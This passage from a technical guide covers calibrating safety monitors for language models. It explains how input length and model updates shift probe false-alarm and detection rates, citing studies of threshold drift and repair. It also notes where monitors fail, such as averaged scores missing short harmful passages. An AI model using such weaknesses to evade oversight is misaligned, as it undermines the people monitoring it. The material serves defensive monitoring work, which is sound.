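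Longer inputs change the alarm rate even if each part of the input is ordinary. Suppose a builder sets the threshold so that 5% of tasks with ten independent checks raise a false alarm. If the agents later take on tasks with 50 such checks, the false-alarm rate per task rises to 22.6%, although the rate per check is the same. A monitor that averages its score over the whole input instead misses short harmful passages, as in the Gemini tests.

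The operator can find either problem by plotting the alarm rate against length and running known abnormal passages inside inputs of different lengths. The remedy is to set the threshold on normal tasks similar in length to those the service now handles. Separate thresholds for short and long tasks would keep detection higher on short tasks, but each length group would need its own 59 normal units for a 5% limit, or 299 for 1%.

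### Model updates

An update to the monitored model can make the threshold wrong. Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1 to every score, normal and abnormal, the false-alarm rate rises to about 9%. The AUROC stays the same because the order of the scores has not changed.

Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect with real models in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones, and then replaced the model with a later public version. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and changed by less than a factor of two in the other seven.

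The largest increase in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B with its instruction-trained version. The AUROC fell by only 0.006, and detection rose from 39.6% to 79.1% because harmful prompts scored higher too. The opposite happened between two instruction-trained versions of the same model. False alarms fell to about a twentieth of their earlier rate, but detection also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%, so an operator who watched only the number of alarms might have mistaken the change for an improvement.

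Checking for this problem takes little effort and no new labels. The builder keeps the normal prompts used to set the threshold, runs them through the updated model and counts how many now score above it. Shire and Kim tried this on probes at many layers. The check flagged 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly left 89% of the others unflagged. A rule based on a large drop in AUROC, or an AUROC below 0.70, flagged only 2% of the changed cases.

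Choosing a new threshold on the stored prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2% of its target, so a 1% target gave rates between 0.98% and 1.02%. It did not always restore the detection rate. After the Mistral update with the largest increase, the new threshold detected 35.1% of harmful prompts, compared with 39.6% before the update.

After an update, the builder should reset the threshold using prompts known to be normal, rather than adjusting it to flag the same share of live traffic as before. Shire and Kim simulated an update during which harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of live traffic. A threshold adjusted to keep the flagged share constant detected only 20.5% to 32.0% of the harmful prompts, because the additional ones pushed the threshold up.

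Some updates also damage the ranking itself. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes for harmful requests, high-stakes requests, personal information and refusals on updated versions of two models. Fine-tuning reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method, compared with 1.9% for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Probes for personal information were the most fragile and those for refusals the most stable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) similarly found that standard probes on Qwen2.5-3B lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 of AUROC after the model was fine-tuned on refusals, while quantisation alone caused no comparable drop.

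Shire and Kim saw almost no change in AUROC in their 18 main comparisons, so the studies' results differ on how often updates damage the ranking. Duan fine-tuned the models and used probes that read the last token, while Shire and Kim used public releases and probes that averaged over tokens. Until someone tests these differences separately, an operator should check both the false-alarm rate on stored normal prompts and the detection rate on known abnormal ones.

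If the ranking has deteriorated, the builder can retrain the probe or try a repair that needs no labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 damaged probes tested, counting a probe as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. But when Shire and Kim used maps of this kind with the old thresholds, one fitting method left the false-alarm rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases, so the builder has to choose a new threshold after a repair too.

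These studies all tested trained probes. A distance score should be easier to maintain because it needs no labelled failures. After a model update, the builder can run the reference set through the new model, recompute the mean and covariance, and set a new threshold on other normal cases. A perplexity filter with a separate scoring model gives the same scores as before, so its false-alarm rate on the same traffic doesn't change. But the updated assistant may comply with prompts that the old one refused, so the builder still has to test which successful jailbreaks the filter catches.
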